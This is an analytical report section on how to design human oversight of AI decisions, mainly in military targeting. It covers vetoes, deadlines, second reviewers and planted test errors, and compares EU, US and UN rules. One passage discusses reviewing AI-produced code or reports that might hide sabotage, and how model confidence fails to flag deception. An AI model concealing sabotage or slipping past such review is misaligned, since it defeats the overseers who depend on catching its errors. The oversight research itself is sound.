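People are more likely to notice that they disagree with a machine if they give their own answer before seeing the machine's. In the experiment with alien puzzles, people under time pressure followed less of the bad advice when they had answered first, though they took longer. Answering first does not reliably stop people from deferring to the machine, since most people in the drone simulation reversed answers they had already given.

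The design fails if the overseer can judge only the machine's final output. Villar argues that targeting software creates this problem when it turns raw data into a target profile. The software has already chosen which features of a person or building matter, so whoever approves the profile lacks the context needed to assess it. She does not object to software that only gathers and displays information, because the person can still work out what is a lawful target.

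An early judgment is useful when it draws on independent information, because the person and the machine can then make different mistakes. That information might be a recent photograph of a building, a call to someone who knows the town, or, for an aircraft, a flight schedule or another unit's radar. The main support for this design is the theory of combined detectors from the first section and cases where the missing fact was available elsewhere.

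Sources that look separate can share a fault, as when one broken transponder caused both of the Tornado's missing replies. An organisation can check for this by asking which single failure would make both sources wrong. It also has to get the separate evidence to the person deciding, which did not happen at Minab.

### The one-way veto

Under a **one-way veto**, the person can stop the machine from using force but cannot order force that the machine advises against. Suppose the machine wrongly fires on 10% of harmless targets and the person, like the Dutch officers, would wrongly fire on 12% when calm (cannon off) and 18% when afraid (cannon on). The system then attacks a harmless target only if both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, that happens in 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of cases when the person is calm and 1.8% when afraid. If the person always defers to the machine, the rate stays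 at 10%.

The veto also causes misses, because both the person and the machine must recognise a real threat before anyone acts on it. We assume that the machine misses 10% of real threats, and that the person misses 5% when calm and 3% when afraid. With a calm person, the joint miss rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. The table gives the results for 1,000 harmless targets and 1,000 real threats, and adds a rule under which either the person or the machine can order force.

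| Rule | Person | Harmless targets attacked | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | – | 100 | 100 |
| One-way veto, independent mistakes | Calm | 12 | 145 |
| One-way veto, independent mistakes | Afraid | 18 | 127 |
| One-way veto | Always defers | 100 | 100 |
| Either can order force, independent mistakes | Calm | 208 | 5 |
| Either can order force, independent mistakes | Afraid | 262 | 3 |

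Fear does much less damage here than deference, adding six wrongful attacks per 1,000 harmless targets compared with 88 for complete deference. Someone who defers half the time and otherwise judges independently would allow 56 wrongful attacks when calm and 59 when afraid. Even a person who never defers may tend to misjudge the same cases as the machine, especially if both rely on the same camera, so the realistic figure for a calm reviewer who never defers is probably well above 12. The Dutch officers were not reviewing a machine's decisions, and these figures only illustrate how the veto works.

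The calm person's veto prevents 88 wrongful attacks and adds 45 misses. With equal numbers of harmless targets and threats, the veto is worth having if a wrongful attack is more than about half as bad as a miss. In a missile raid, if 900 of every 1,000 objects on the radar are real threats, the same veto prevents about nine wrongful attacks and adds about 41 misses, so a wrongful attack would have to be more than 4.6 times as bad as a miss. Letting either the person or the machine order the use of force nearly eliminates misses but at least doubles the number of harmless targets attacked.

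### Sending only selected cases to people

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, helps explain why an organisation might want people to review fewer decisions. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so there are probably fewer tasks now where human review would improve the results.

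One remedy is to let the machine decide when it is confident and to pass doubtful cases to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered the questions. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of choosing between the two by confidence was right 69.3% of the time.

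That is about four more right answers out of 952, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. The possible gain was limited anyway, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Giving people exactly those questions would have raised the score to about 78%. The model's confidence was a poor guide to finding them, since it was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

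Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly but by only five on those it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The help worked mainly by getting people to adopt the model's correct answers, which does not help an overseer whose job is to catch the incorrect ones.

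Breaking questions into smaller parts worked well for some tasks, such as finding facts in a long text, but did not help with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation, the model produced questions about its surface topic, such as the gardening advice in it, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

These results matter for reviewing the work of AI systems, such as code or reports that might conceal sabotage. People were better at spotting manipulation and everyday signs of fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. On one set of deception questions, people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one answer out of 60. Human reviewers may therefore catch some things the model misses, but an organisation should not use the AI's confidence to choose which outputs they read, because they would never see its confident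 mistakes. Choosing outputs at random, or by how much harm an error could do, would include some of those mistakes. The participants were members of the public, and experts might catch more.

In targeting, the same failure would let a high-confidence misidentification lead to an attack without human review. Heavy workloads create another risk. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, expect people who fall behind a fast system to improvise. These people may approve decisions in batches, accept recommendations without reading them, or change the settings without permission so that the machine handles more by itself. A rule that sends only doubtful cases to people could then remain officially in place while fewer cases count as doubtful.

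### When time runs out

When a person is on the loop, the attack goes ahead if they run out of time to stop it. If the system must instead wait for an answer before using force, hesitation holds back the attack. A similar rule in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft from choosing new targets by itself if it loses contact with its operator.

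A rule that cancels an attack unless a person approves it before a deadline suits targets such as a building or a person on a target list, where waiting often does little harm. It is dangerous for a ship under missile attack, because an enemy could send enough decoys to keep the crew busy until the real missiles arrived. The case for the rule rests on this reasoning, not on trials. The rule could also fail unnoticed if people who know that silence cancels an attack begin to approve everything just before the deadline.

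*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a minimum delay of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay, and it would not apply to defences against incoming rockets and shells. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to require by law a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions.

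The figure of five seconds comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and those with more than about seven gained little from the extra time. An overseer may need longer, because a driver can look up and see the road, while an overseer may have to compare two satellite pictures. Even the alien puzzles took people more than a minute when they were not hurried. ARI also cites the Tornado, and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. But the British inquiry found that the crew that fired on it had about a minute to decide, and still fired because they had almost nothing to check the symbol against. Five seconds may be enough to notice something glaring, such as a child in the picture, but not to investigate.

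### Second reviewers and planted errors

Two reviewers who each catch half of a machine's errors will together catch 75%, if their mistakes are independent and either of them can stop the attack. Their wrongful overrides also add up. If each overturns 5% of the right decisions, together they overturn almost 10%. For 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 100 are wrong, that gives:

| Reviewers | Wrong attacks stopped | Right attacks stopped |
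|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 45 |
| Two | 75 | 88 |

The second reviewer stops 25 more wrong attacks but also 43 more right ones, so it is worth having only if a wrong attack is more than about 1.7 times as bad as stopping a right one. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for a strike on a house, but perhaps not for defence against missiles.

Some evidence suggests that pooling independent judgments helps. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where several people answered each question alone, the majority was right 49.9% of the time and individuals 43.5%. Judgments that are not independent add little, as the repeated reviews of the Minab entry showed. A second reviewer who sees the first one's signature may trust it, so it would be better to hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has given one.

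Planted test cases would show whether any of these designs works. Supervisors mix proposals they know to be wrong into the real ones, and the share that reviewers stop is the catch rate. They also plant proposals they know to be right, and the share of those that reviewers stop is the wrongful override rate. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. With 50 planted errors, supervisors could measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 14 percentage points, and with 200, to within about seven.

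Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention and lose the skills needed to step in. A reviewer who checks 500 proposals from a machine with a 2% error rate will encounter about ten errors. Adding forty planted errors would raise the share of wrong proposals to about 9% and make looking for errors feel less pointless.

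The measurement would mislead if reviewers learned to recognise the fakes, or if the fakes were easier to spot than real errors. Results from a quiet week might also be a poor guide to how reviewers perform in a frightening one. A planted target must never be able to reach a weapon. The F/A-18 accident began with a false track on a screen and an order meant only as a precaution. Planting errors in recorded missions, or in target files that people review days before any attack, would be safer than planting them in a live air-defence system.

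### What current rules require

None of the main rules on human oversight requires a minimum time for a decision, independent information, or measurement of how often overseers catch errors. The rules cover training and understanding of the machine in more detail.

| Rules | Time | Information | Competence | Force over weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No minimum | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Competence, training and authority | Excludes purely military systems |
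| US Directive 3000.09 | No minimum, but attacks must stay within the intended time and area | Displays that trained operators can readily understand | Adequate training | Binds the Pentagon, but a rewrite is under way |
| UN draft of December 2025 | No minimum, but limits on duration | Understandable displays | Training in the system's capabilities and limits | Not binding |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop the system, and they must be aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. These requirements were due to apply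 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 or, for some products, August 2028. Article 2 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act.

The American directive requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or get further instructions from the operator. This rule resembles the mission limits Santoro favours. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that almost any of the designs compared here would meet, including several that would fail to catch errors.

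At the UN, the group of experts on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair told delegates that the report affirmed a need for human judgment and control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, so the December 2025 draft is not a reliable guide to the final text. That draft called for measures against automation bias as well as the limits on missions. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Turkey said for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

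ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva in November extended the talks to 2028 without committing countries to binding rules. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russian objections weakened the text overnight. By 3:30 on the last morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also describes the final text as softened. Because the talks work by consensus, any country can block a minimum decision time or a duty to measure catch rates.
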